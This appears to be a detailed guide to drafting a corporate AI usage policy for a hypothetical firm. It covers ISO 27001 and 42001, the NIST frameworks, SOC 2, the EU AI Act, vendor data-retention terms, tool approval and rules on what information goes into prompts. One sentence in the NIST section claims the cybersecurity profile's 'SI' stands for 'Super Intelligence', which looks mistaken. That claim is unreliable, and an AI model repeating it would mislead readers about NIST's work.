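NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. Its four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, are divided into outcomes for an organization to reach. The framework doesn't prescribe the text of a usage policy, but several outcomes are hard to reach without one. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it. Govern 2.2 covers training for staff and partners, and Govern 6.1 covers risks from third parties, including infringement of their intellectual property.

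Measure 3.3 goes further than a typical security policy by calling for ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. At Brackwell, the policy would have to give rejected applicants somewhere to write and name the person who reads their messages. NIST matches most of its framework's outcomes with clauses and controls in ISO 42001, so a firm that has adopted that standard has already done much of the work needed to achieve them.

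NIST added a generative AI profile, also voluntary, in July 2024. It applies the framework to tools such as chatbots and describes twelve risks, including false output, which NIST calls confabulation, and overreliance on the tools. Its suggested actions include writing acceptable use policies for generative AI, so a company that follows it should have rules on prohibited uses.

A third NIST document, the cybersecurity profile for AI, is unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) issued the preliminary draft, and the comment period ran from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. The draft has three focus areas: protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI in cyber defence (Defend) and resisting attacks that use AI (Thwart). NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now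 uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft has "AI", so a search for the old name may miss it. A company can use the draft for ideas, but shouldn't promise customers that it complies.

For a SOC 2 report, an outside certified public accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant gives a professional opinion, called an attestation, and the company receives a report rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

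For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its own controls, and an accountant tests whatever AI rules it chooses to include. Suppose one of Brackwell's controls is that new employees acknowledge the AI usage policy within 30 days. The accountant might pick 15 new employees and ask for their dated acknowledgements. If two are missing, the accountant notes the exception in the report that Brackwell's customers read, whereas an ISO 27001 certificate doesn't show customers what an auditor found. A company should therefore include only rules it can prove it followed for the whole period the report covers.

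### The EU AI Act

Control 5.31 brings laws into an ISMS by requiring an organization to identify, document and keep up to date the legal, regulatory and contractual requirements relevant to information security. Data protection law is the most obvious example for AI use. Some of the AI Act's requirements, such as telling job applicants that AI is involved, are not about information security, so a company could meet 5.31 in full and still break the Act. One register of all laws on AI is therefore safer than a register for security law alone.

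The AI Act regulates deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their work), among others. If Brackwell opened an office in Dublin, it would be a deployer in the EU, even if it used only a licensed assistant.

#### AI literacy

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this requirement from 27 July 2026. Deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who use AI systems on their behalf. They must take into account those people's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people affected, but they don't have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

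The EU's stated reason was that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organization and was a particular burden on smaller ones, but a duty remains. Brackwell's half-hour session for support staff is the right kind of measure, but its recruiters would need something different because their tool affects applicants. Older guides can mislead. The compliance site AI Act Register Pilot, for example, gives the duty in its earlier form, with the "sufficient level" wording.

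#### High-risk systems

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as filtering job applications. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26's application from 2 August 2026 without changing its wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

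From December 2027, Brackwell would have to use its screening tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties to monitor the system, ensure data quality, and inform those concerned and suspend use if a risk appears. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

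Employers that use high-risk AI have two separate duties to inform people. Under paragraph 7, given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, such as a tool that scores employees for promotion. Deployers must also inform people who are subject to decisions involving high-risk AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* sets out. This second duty would cover outside applicants, who aren't yet workers.

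An exception for existing systems could spare Brackwell these duties for a while. If the vendor put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the tool's design changes significantly after that date. Relying on this would be unwise because vendors update online software often, and a customer may not know which update was significant.

According to AI Act Register Pilot, a company that builds a general-purpose model into CV screening becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. It is less certain that one recruiter typing a request into a general assistant changes its purpose. The Commission has published draft guidelines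 on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), but these could change.

Brackwell has good reason to avoid the question. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor normally has to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Brackwell can avoid this problem with one sentence in its usage policy: "Do not use the company assistant to score, rank or reject job applicants."

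Certification to 42001 would help Brackwell organize this work but would not prove compliance with the Act. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows that 42001 has become a European standard, with "EN" in its number. But only harmonized standards, whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal for that purpose, give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### One policy or several

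The case for a single policy is that staff don't care where a rule comes from. A recruiter needs to know which tool to use, what she may put into it and when to overrule it. A rule that she reads a sample of low-scoring applications can help meet 42001, the NIST framework and Article 26 at once, but three separate documents would probably word it differently. The guidance on A.2.3 of 42001 lets an organization either update its existing policies or put the provisions in its AI policy. Annex D also recommends managing security and privacy for AI together with the rest of the organization's systems.

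Putting all of these rules in one policy would cause practical problems. Top management issues the 42001 AI policy, so if that policy also listed approved tools, the chief executive would have to approve every new one. A page on screening tools would make the policy longer for everyone at Brackwell, though most employees never recruit anyone. Brackwell's ISO 27001 certificate covers its software, not its hiring. If the firm puts its fair-hiring promises in an ISMS document, a missed quarterly comparison of interview rates could lead to a finding against that certificate.

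I expect most firms to do best with a single usage policy containing the rules all staff need, and a separate procedure for a specialized use such as recruitment. A firm that adopts ISO 42001 can put a one-page AI policy above them. The security manager then keeps a list of which rule meets which requirement, so that staff never need to see the control numbers. A firm that is subject only to ISO 27001 and Article 4 doesn't need a second document.

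The table shows what each framework contributes to such a policy as of late 2026.

| Framework | What the policy must contain | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Rules on handling information in AI tools, based on the firm's own risk assessment | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management's AI policy, plus processes and objectives for responsible use and a limit to intended uses | A certification body |
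| NIST AI framework and generative AI profile | Nothing mandatory. Roles in oversight and prohibited uses are the useful additions | Nobody, unless a customer asks |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Nothing yet, as it is a draft | Nobody |
| SOC 2 | The AI rules that the firm presents as its controls | A certified public accountant |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No set text, but the firm must support staff's AI literacy | National authorities |
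| EU AI Act, Article 26 | For high-risk uses such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027: following the instructions, human oversight, monitoring and informing people | National authorities |

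## Which tools and uses the policy covers

A single usage policy for Brackwell has to specify who must follow it, which software counts as an AI tool and what staff may do with each tool. Where it is vague, employees will decide for themselves, usually choosing whatever saves time.

### Who the policy binds

Clause 7.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires "persons doing work under the organization's control" to be aware of the security policy and of what follows if they don't conform. This covers contract developers as well as permanent employees. For an AI usage policy, the practical test is who directs the work. A freelance developer who takes tasks from a Brackwell team leader should follow Brackwell's policy. The staff of the printing firm that posts Brackwell's paper payslips take instructions from their own employer, and most will never see the policy. Brackwell can set rules for them only through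 its contract with the printer.

The security company Sophos suggests that a policy could cover all employees, contractors, vendors and partners, or only some of them. Covering everyone would make it harder to meet control 5.1, which expects the relevant people to acknowledge a policy. Brackwell would struggle to show that every printer's operator had done so.

The policy can cover people outside the scope of the ISO certificate. Brackwell's recruiters, for example, work outside that scope but can still leak a salary list.

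### What counts as an AI tool

A policy that defines AI tools by product name goes out of date quickly. Sophos's examples of generative AI include Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in 2024. A list of names also misses new products and AI features inside other software.

Defining AI by function keeps a policy current for longer but can make it cover too much. The ICO defines AI as a range of technologies that mimic human intelligence to solve complex tasks, and its examples include chatbots, scheduling and email filtering, so a spam filter counts as AI. Most ICO staff won't notice, because the IT department supplies the filter. Whoever introduces software has more work, because the ICO requires technical documentation for all AI functionality it adopts, including a detailed description of the training data. Few email vendors are likely to supply that for a spam filter.

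Sophos's definition is narrower, covering technologies that generate text, images, sound or other work content in response to prompts. That excludes the spam filter, but arguably also the tool that scores Brackwell's job applicants, which returns a number without anyone prompting it.

Neither definition deals well with spelling and grammar checkers. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compared the AI policies of ten news organizations and ten universities in Europe, and found that exact definitions were rare. University policies often treated grammar and spelling help as the safest use of AI. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, typically doesn't ask students to declare it. That makes sense for a university worried about who did the work, but for information security, a grammar checker that sends every sentence to its vendor is no safer than a chatbot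 that does the same.

Brackwell could use this wording:

> An AI tool is any software or software feature that uses a trained model to write, summarize, translate, transcribe or create content, to score or rank people, or to take actions for a user. It counts whether it runs online or on your own device. Spelling correction, spam filtering and virus scanning built into the company's standard software do not count.

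This definition covers a grammar extension that an employee adds to her browser, but not the spelling check in the company's word processor. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a borderline case. The policy should name someone to decide such cases and publish the answers next to the list of approved tools. Product names belong in that list, not in the policy.

### What an approval refers to

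An approved tool is a combination of a product, an account type, settings and permitted uses. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, conversations in personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts can help train OpenAI's models unless the user turns this off. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces. A policy that lists only "ChatGPT" as approved would therefore allow a support agent with both a personal and a workspace account to paste a payroll query into the personal one.

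She could turn off training in her personal account, but Brackwell couldn't check whether she had, and the setting doesn't cover everything. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate training setting for the wider programming environment.

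Settings also matter in company accounts. A workspace can connect ChatGPT to outside applications, which receive parts of the user's content and handle it under their own terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim responsibility for the data once those applications receive it. OpenAI also doesn't promise that content will be secure in beta features. The business agreement doesn't cover OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, even when an employee signs in with her company account.

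The last element is the permitted use. OpenAI allows only non-commercial use of ChatGPT's spoken output, so Brackwell couldn't use it in the recorded message for waiting customers. Uses can also cause problems without breaking any vendor's terms. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. One interviewee described staff using approved technology, on data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Another described an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay without breaching any access control. The interviewees were senior people describing their own organizations, so their accounts show how such problems arise but not how often.

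Sophos suggests that an organization could approve each new use and prohibit certain uses unless someone grants an exception. Its examples show how hard such lists are to write. It gives first drafts of internal documents as a permitted use of free tools through personal accounts, but it also requires special approval for entering any information that identifies the organization, which most internal documents contain.

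A rule that covers all four elements can still be short:

> You may use the company assistant, signed in with your Brackwell account, to draft, summarize and translate text. Do not connect it to other applications. Ask the tool's owner before you use it for anything else. A private account with the same vendor is not approved.

### What to check in the vendor's terms

Whoever approves a tool should find out whether the vendor trains on customer data, how long it keeps the data, who can read it, where it goes, which subcontractors receive it, how to get it deleted and how the vendor announces changes. Under the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, the answers depend heavily on the plan.

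Anthropic also separates consumer from commercial accounts for model training. Its *How long do you store my data?* describes how the company treats the chats of consumers who let it use them to improve Claude. The account holder makes that choice, so an employer can't make it for staff who use private accounts.

**Retention.** ChatGPT keeps business users' chats indefinitely unless they delete them. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit, but OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) gives the minimum as 90 days. Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* gives a minimum of 30 days for Claude. If Brackwell has promised customers to erase support conversations after 60 days, it could automate the deletion with Claude's Enterprise plan but not with ChatGPT's.

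Exceptions can last much longer. On its commercial plans, Anthropic keeps content that its systems flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and data attached to user feedback for five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. A support agent who clicks thumbs up on a helpful answer about someone's sick pay could therefore cause Brackwell to break its 60-day promise. Brackwell can address this with one line in the policy telling staff not to rate answers that contain customer data.

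**Human review.** Few vendors can promise that nobody will read a conversation. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, an archive of OpenAI's terms captured in July 2026, OpenAI says it limits access to business data from its API to authorized employees and specialized outside contractors. The employees may need the data for engineering support, investigating suspected abuse or legal compliance. A customer should ask who can read the data, for what reasons, and whether the vendor logs each access.

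**Location.** Vendors may store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ten regions, including the UK, where eligible customers can store content. It lists only the United States and Europe as regions where they can choose to run the model. It doesn't list the Business plan among those eligible for regional storage. A firm that has promised to keep payroll data in the UK needs to know where the vendor will process the data as well as where it will store it.

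**Subcontractors.** Under the data processing addendum to OpenAI's business contracts (OpenAI, 2025), the customer gives OpenAI general permission to use the subcontractors on its list. OpenAI can announce a new subcontractor in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have subscribed to these notices. The customer then has 30 days to object, and if the two can't agree, either may end the contract. Brackwell should therefore subscribe with a shared mailbox, so that staff still see the notices after an employee leaves.

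**Deletion.** Under the same addendum, OpenAI returns or deletes personal data after the contract ends "at Customer's instruction", so someone at Brackwell has to give that instruction. The addendum also makes the customer responsible for settings such as retention periods. It states that the parties don't intend to transfer sensitive data, unless a user includes it unexpectedly. Brackwell's payroll records routinely include sickness, so it should settle this with the vendor in writing before any such record is entered.

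**Notice of changes.** In its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. This promise doesn't cover new features that widen what the service does with data.

A new model can also come with different terms. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable "covered" models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing keep that arrangement for other models but must switch retention on to use covered models. If Brackwell approved a coding tool on the basis of zero retention, a developer who wants to use a covered model in it is asking for a new approval, even though the product hasn't changed.

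### From request to exit

The head of support at Brackwell wants a tool that transcribes customers' phone calls and writes the case notes. Requesting it should take her a few minutes. The ICO starts with a short form, called a screener, that covers the problem, the job AI would do, the likely benefit and any known legal or ethical issues. The ICO asks for a full specification only once the screener has support, so people don't fill in a long form for an idea that won't go ahead.

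**Business purpose.** Brackwell's 35 support agents each take about 12 calls a day and spend five minutes writing up each one. The firm can later judge the tool against this total of 35 hours a day. The ICO also requires staff to consider alternatives and costs over the tool's whole life. A shorter case form with drop-down menus might save half the time at no risk.

Four Annex A controls apply to supplier assessment. Control 5.19 requires a process for managing the risks of using a supplier's products, and 5.20 requires the organization to agree security requirements with each supplier. Control 5.21 extends risk management to the supply chain behind the product, which for an AI tool often includes a separate company that built the model. Under 5.22, the organization keeps monitoring the supplier and managing changes in its service. With a large vendor, agreeing requirements will mostly mean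 comparing the standard terms with Brackwell's needs and rejecting the tool if the gap is too wide. A vendor's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is useful evidence about the vendor's security, but it doesn't show whether Brackwell has chosen the right settings.

Control 5.23 requires processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services. Under this control, Brackwell decides who administers the workspace, how staff sign in and which features stay off. It should also plan how it would leave the service now, before buying, while it can still negotiate terms.

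**Risk assessment.** On Brackwell's scale, a leak of call transcripts scores 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood. Multiplied together, these give 12, which is above the firm's limit of 8. The firm has the vendor delete audio after transcription, keeps transcripts for no more than 30 days and gives only the support team access to them. These measures reduce the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. A wrong amount in a case note is a separate risk that affects integrity.

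**Tool validation** means testing, before release, that the tool works well enough for its intended use. The ICO wants organisations to give staff access to AI only after a documented test shows that it works within specified safety and performance limits. Brackwell's staff record 60 scripted calls with invented customers, a range of accents and some background noise, and the tool gets every amount right.

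Sixty clean calls in a row are good evidence that the tool's error rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. If the tool made a mistake in 5% of calls, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean calls. At 420 calls a day, even a 1% rate would mean about four wrong notes daily, so agents still have to check the notes.

**Inventory.** Control 5.9 requires an inventory of information and associated assets, with an owner for each. Brackwell adds the tool to the inventory it already keeps:

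| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Call-notes feature of the phone system |
| Account | Company workspace, single sign-on |
| Settings | Training off, audio deleted after transcription, transcripts kept 30 days, outside applications off |
| Permitted use | Case notes on support calls. Not for personnel or recruitment calls |
| Owner | Head of support |
| Validation | 60 scripted calls, no wrong amounts |
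| Next review | In 12 months, or when the model, terms, users or data change |
| Exit | Export notes as text, then instruct the vendor to delete |

The ICO keeps its AI inventory in its service catalogue, partly for auditors and partly to help staff be productive. Brackwell should publish the first four rows, because an agent who can look up a tool quickly is less likely to guess. The Financial Times goes further and tracks its use of AI in an internal register, as Kaffee and colleagues note. A newspaper may need to trace which AI system was used for which article, but a register of tools is enough for most firms.

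**Re-review.** The ICO treats a material change in a tool's scope, impact, users or data source as a new use case, which needs its own approval. The model may also change without any action by Brackwell. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that model updates can change how an AI system behaves and create new vulnerabilities after deployment. One of the Australian interviewees complained that vendors change the model whenever they want and don't disclose which one is running. Brackwell can keep its 60 test calls and rerun them every quarter, whether or not the vendor announces a change.

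The ICO makes a named sponsor, probably a director, responsible for formally retiring a tool. According to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, a person removed from a ChatGPT workspace loses access at once, but what happens to their conversations depends on the plan and the retention policy. Cancelling the subscription therefore isn't enough. Brackwell also has to export what it needs, instruct the vendor to delete the rest, remove the tool from the published list and tell staff.

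### Hard cases

#### A feature that arrives in an update

Brackwell's customer database gets a new "summarize history" button. The database is approved, but nobody has assessed the feature. This appears to be common. In the Australian interviews, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that vendors were "effectively turning [features] on" and that notices of new AI features could be "embedded in small text".

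Under Brackwell's definition, the button is an AI tool and isn't on the list, so staff may not use it. But an agent can hardly know that a button is off limits when it appears in software her employer tells her to use. The database's owner should therefore be responsible for reading the release notes and turning off new AI features until someone has assessed them. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 supports this by requiring an organization to review the consequences of unintended changes and act on any harm. If the vendor provides no way to turn a feature off, the owner has to assess it quickly and warn staff in the meantime.

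#### A guest's meeting recorder

A consultant joins a video call with Brackwell's developers and records it with her own transcription tool. Brackwell's list of approved tools doesn't help, because she works for another firm and the tool isn't Brackwell's. The transcript goes into her employer's account. With ChatGPT's record mode, for example, transcripts follow the retention rules set by the workspace's administrator, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, and here the administrator works for the consultant's firm.

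The rule has to apply to the Brackwell employee who hosts the call. She should ask at the start whether anyone is recording or transcribing, since some recorders run on the guest's laptop and don't appear in the list of participants. If the meeting will cover confidential matters, she asks the guest to stop the recorder or postpones those items. A customer recording a call about its own payroll is much less of a concern, because the data belongs to the customer.

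#### A browser extension

A writing assistant installed as a browser extension may be able to read every page the employee opens, including the support console. Approval of the assistant's website doesn't cover this access, because on the website the employee chooses what to paste. Brackwell should list each extension as a separate tool, even if it comes from an approved vendor, and have its IT department allow only listed extensions on company laptops.

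#### A model that runs locally

When a developer runs a downloaded open model on his laptop, no vendor receives the data, so most questions about terms and subcontractors disappear. The risk to integrity remains, and so does the question of where the model file came from, which falls under control 5.21. If he gives the model customer records, his laptop now holds copies that nobody else knows about. In the Australian study, one organization learned that staff had built their own systems for searching internal documents only when they wanted to share them.

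Brackwell's 2019 sentence about unapproved online services doesn't apply to a model that isn't online, so the new definition includes software on the user's own device. The approval can be as simple as naming the model, its version and its source, and allowing its use on a company laptop with invented test data.

#### A supplier that uses AI

Brackwell's printing firm starts using an AI service to read the addresses on returned payslips and sort them. Brackwell's usage policy doesn't bind the printer, but under control 5.20 Brackwell can add a contract term requiring the printer to ask before using AI on Brackwell's data, name the AI vendor and rule out training on that data. Contracts signed before 2023 are unlikely to contain such a term, so Brackwell should first add it to contracts with suppliers who hold payroll records.

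Brackwell is also a supplier. When its support staff put a customer's payroll data into an assistant, the assistant's vendor becomes a subcontractor from that customer's point of view, and OpenAI's addendum provides for this. Brackwell has to check what it has promised customers about subcontractors in its contracts before it approves the tool for their data.

### A faster route for low-risk tools

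Full approval of a tool can take weeks, and staff often use an unapproved one while they wait. Several of the Australian interviewees described this, and one said that an organization working in five-year planning cycles can't adapt quickly enough to take advantage of new technology.

The relevant ICO board or function may fast-track AI with minimal or low risk on two conditions. Staff must have completed the necessary data protection and equality impact assessments, with the risks documented as low or minimal. The ICO must also have already assessed and demonstrated the costs and benefits of a similar use.

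The objection to this route is that somebody has to judge a risk to be low before anyone has looked closely, and similarity between tools is a poor guide to risk. Two meeting summarizers can do the same job while one vendor trains on the transcripts and the other deletes them. The ICO's first condition addresses much of this by requiring the impact assessments up front, but that also limits how much time the route can save. The second condition excludes the first tool of any kind. There is also little evidence of how well the route works, since the ICO's March 2026 version still told staff to go through the product owner until a formal approval process was in place.

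Brackwell could base its fast track on what it has already checked. A new use of an approved tool, with the same account, settings and kind of data, would need only a line in the inventory and the owner's approval, decided within two working days. A new vendor would always go through the supplier assessment, however harmless the tool looks, because the important differences between vendors are in their terms. The security manager would review the fast-track decisions every quarter. If she would have refused one in ten, the fast track is too loose.

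## What information may be entered into AI tools

A support agent can check Brackwell's list of approved tools to see which ones she may use. She still has to decide whether to paste in the payslip on her screen, which depends on what happens to the text after she submits it.

### Where a prompt goes

A prompt is whatever a user sends to an AI tool, including attachments. The user's browser encrypts it for transmission, but the vendor's systems decrypt it on arrival because the model needs readable text. With every new message, the service adds the vendor's own instructions and the earlier messages in the conversation, and the model answers from all of it. If a user attaches one customer's payslip at nine and asks about another customer in the same conversation at four, the model still has access to the payslip.

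Attachments often contain more than the user sees. A spreadsheet may have hidden columns, and a contract may still carry its tracked changes.

Most services then store the conversation so that the user can return to it, and they may keep further copies for security, backup and abuse checks. Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* compares what vendors publish about this. Human reviewers read a subset of chats in Google's personal Gemini app, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years. In Microsoft's Copilot for organizations, the customer's own administrators can search stored prompts and answers. Colleagues may therefore be able to read a chat in which an agent asks the company assistant how to word a complaint about her manager.

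Answering a question doesn't change the model. A conversation changes the model only if the vendor later selects that conversation for training, a separate process that adjusts the model's internal numbers. Until then, the conversation is stored like any other file.

### Disclosure, leaks and training

When someone enters information into an AI tool, the vendor receives it, other people may get hold of it, and a future model may reproduce it. Policies often merge these three risks into one warning about "leaking data to AI", but the risks differ in likelihood and need different remedies.

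Entering information into an AI tool discloses it to the vendor. This is harmless if a contract covers the disclosure, but can otherwise be a data breach. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had received several breach reports about staff who shared patients' or customers' data with chatbots (*Caution*, 2024). It was concerned that the chatbot companies could gain unauthorized access to the data, regardless of what they then did with it.

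The municipality of Eindhoven had such a breach in the autumn of 2025. As Illingworth recounts, staff uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including documents on young people in care, internal reports and CVs. The council found out through a sample check of its outgoing traffic. It notified the regulator on 23 October 2025 and banned public AI sites for staff the same day. At first it couldn't say how much data staff had uploaded. In June 2026 the broadcaster NOS reported that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month, and that OpenAI had not confirmed the deletion the council had asked for.

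The best-known case dates from March 2023, when Samsung's semiconductor division let its engineers use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, the magazine *Economist Korea* reported three incidents. One engineer had pasted in faulty source code to find a fix, another had pasted in code for spotting defective equipment, and a third employee had entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, about 170 words of English. That blocks a long program, but a person's name, salary and bank details still fit. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI on company devices. The press reports established that employees had sent trade secrets to an outside company and that Samsung couldn't make it return them. They did not establish that the code was used for training or that rivals read it, though the story is often told that way.

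Leaks to other people are rarer but do happen. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas et al., 2026) describes a 2023 flaw in a software library that OpenAI used, which exposed some users' chat titles, names and banking details to other users. In October 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a larger exposure at the AI service 302.ai that included private chats and business documents. Both were ordinary security failures at companies that hold a lot of other people's text, unrelated to how the models work, so the usual supplier checks and short retention periods are the right defence.

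Reuse in training has the weakest evidence of the three. The Dutch lawyer Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, warns that a chatbot could show fragments of one user's input to another who asks a similar question. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues did get ChatGPT to output parts of its training data, partly by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. They confirmed the matches against a large collection of web text, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT can memorize web pages, but not that it would reproduce a payslip pasted in once. A single document among billions is much less likely to be memorized than text that appears on hundreds of sites. But nobody can rule it out, and deleting the chat doesn't remove what a finished model has learned.

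A vendor's promise not to train on customer data therefore addresses the least documented of these risks. The promise is worth having, but a policy that requires nothing else would allow a tool that keeps every prompt for years on a badly secured server.

### A rule by class of information and type of tool

Three controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 can be combined into a better rule. Control 5.12 requires an organization to classify information by its needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability and by the requirements of interested parties, such as clients. Control 5.13 requires procedures for labelling information according to that classification. Control 5.14 requires rules for every type of information transfer, within the organization and to other parties. Sending a prompt to a vendor is a transfer to another party, so an organization that already has rules on emailing payroll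 files can extend them to chatbots.

Brackwell sorts information into four classes and AI tools into three tiers. The lowest tier is everything it hasn't approved, including personal accounts with approved vendors. The middle tier is its company assistant and coding tool, which are under contract and have training on company data turned off. The highest tier contains tools each approved for one named kind of sensitive data, such as the call-notes feature for support calls.

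| Information | Private account or unapproved tool | Company assistant or coding tool | Tool approved for that data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: price list, help pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal: staff handbook, routine meeting notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential: source code, supplier contracts, masked payroll records | No | Yes, unless a client's terms forbid it | Yes, if the tool's entry names it |
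| Restricted: payroll records, bank details, health information | No | No | Yes, if the tool's entry names it |
| Passwords and access keys | No | No | No |

Some organizations build the highest tier themselves. Argonne, a US national laboratory that handles classified research, gave its staff a chatbot called Argo in January 2024. It ran on a private copy of an OpenAI model, stored no prompts or answers, and sent none to OpenAI (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025, *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*). Few firms of 200 people would pay for that, but Brackwell can get part of the benefit by approving one narrow tool at a time.

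The "yes" for public information in unapproved tools may look lax, but a ban on entering what is already on the website would be hard to justify to staff. The danger is in the wording around the document. "Raise every price in this list by 12% from 1 April" discloses a price rise that customers don't know about yet, even though the list itself is on the website. The rule therefore has to cover the whole prompt:

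> Check the classification of any information before you enter it into an AI tool. If it has no label, treat it as confidential. Anything you export or copy from the support console is restricted unless you used the masked export. You may enter public information into any AI website. Enter internal and confidential information only into the company assistant or coding tool, signed in with your Brackwell account. Enter restricted information only into a tool whose entry in the approved list names that information. These rules cover everything you send, including attachments, hidden columns, earlier messages and your own wording. Never enter a password or access key. If you do, tell the security manager at once so we can replace it.

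The sentence about the support console makes up for a weakness in labelling. When someone copies a single paragraph from a document, the label in the header isn't copied with it. Staff can always tell which system they copied from, so classifying pasted text by its source works better.

*Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* (2023), from FS-ISAC, an information-sharing body for banks and other financial firms, offers a permissive and a stringent version of each rule. The permissive version has employees "consider" removing company references and limiting personal data, while the stringent one forbids them to share personal data or internal intellectual property. Both apply to free and paid services alike, although a footnote lets a firm relax the stringent rule if it holds the keys to its data at the vendor. Treating free and paid services alike made more sense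 in 2023, when most outside services trained on queries. Today the stringent version would stop a Brackwell agent from using a contracted assistant for the work the firm bought it for. Under the permissive version, an auditor could hardly establish whether anyone had broken a rule to "consider" something.

#### Credentials, code and clients' secrets

Control 5.17 requires an organization to advise staff on handling passwords and similar secrets. These secrets need their own row in the matrix because a model never needs the real values. A developer whose program can't connect to a database may paste in the entire configuration file, including the access key, when a placeholder would get the same answer. Error logs and screenshots can expose keys in the same way. Brackwell has to replace any exposed key, because anyone who has seen it can still use it after the conversation is deleted.

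Brackwell classifies source code as confidential because it is the product and can show an attacker where the product is weak. FS-ISAC suggests replacing variable names with generic ones before sharing code. This works for a few pasted lines, but not for a coding tool that opens the whole project folder. For such a tool, the firm has to rely on the contract, the settings and control 8.4, which covers access to source code. It should also check what else is in the folder, because developers sometimes test payroll software with copies of real payslips, which are restricted regardless of how the code is classified.

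Clients can impose a stricter classification than Brackwell would choose. Suppose a hotel group asks for the cost of redundancy pay at three sites whose closure it hasn't announced. The file names no employees, so Brackwell might have classed it as internal. But if the contract forbids disclosure to any third party without consent, the AI assistant's vendor may well count as one. Staff can't be expected to remember every contract's terms, so the account manager should check each contract once and mark the client's folder "no AI tools" if it has such a clause. The confidentiality agreements that staff sign under control 6.6 can then refer to the marking.

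### Personal data

Control 5.34 requires an organization to identify and meet its privacy obligations. Most of a British firm's obligations come from the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. They depend on whether the firm is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles it on a controller's behalf. Brackwell is the controller for its staff's records but a processor for its customers' payrolls. Pinsent Masons' *ICO examines businesses' gen-AI data protection responsibilities* reports a lawyer's advice that businesses must understand when they, rather than the developer, are the controller for personal data in prompts.

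A vendor that trains its own models on prompts is using them for its own purposes, which makes it hard to describe as only a processor. Organizations that jointly decide purposes and means are joint controllers and must set out who does what. The ICO acknowledged in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that these roles are harder to allocate in generative AI than in simpler supply chains. Brackwell can avoid most of the difficulty by using only accounts whose prompts the vendor doesn't train on.

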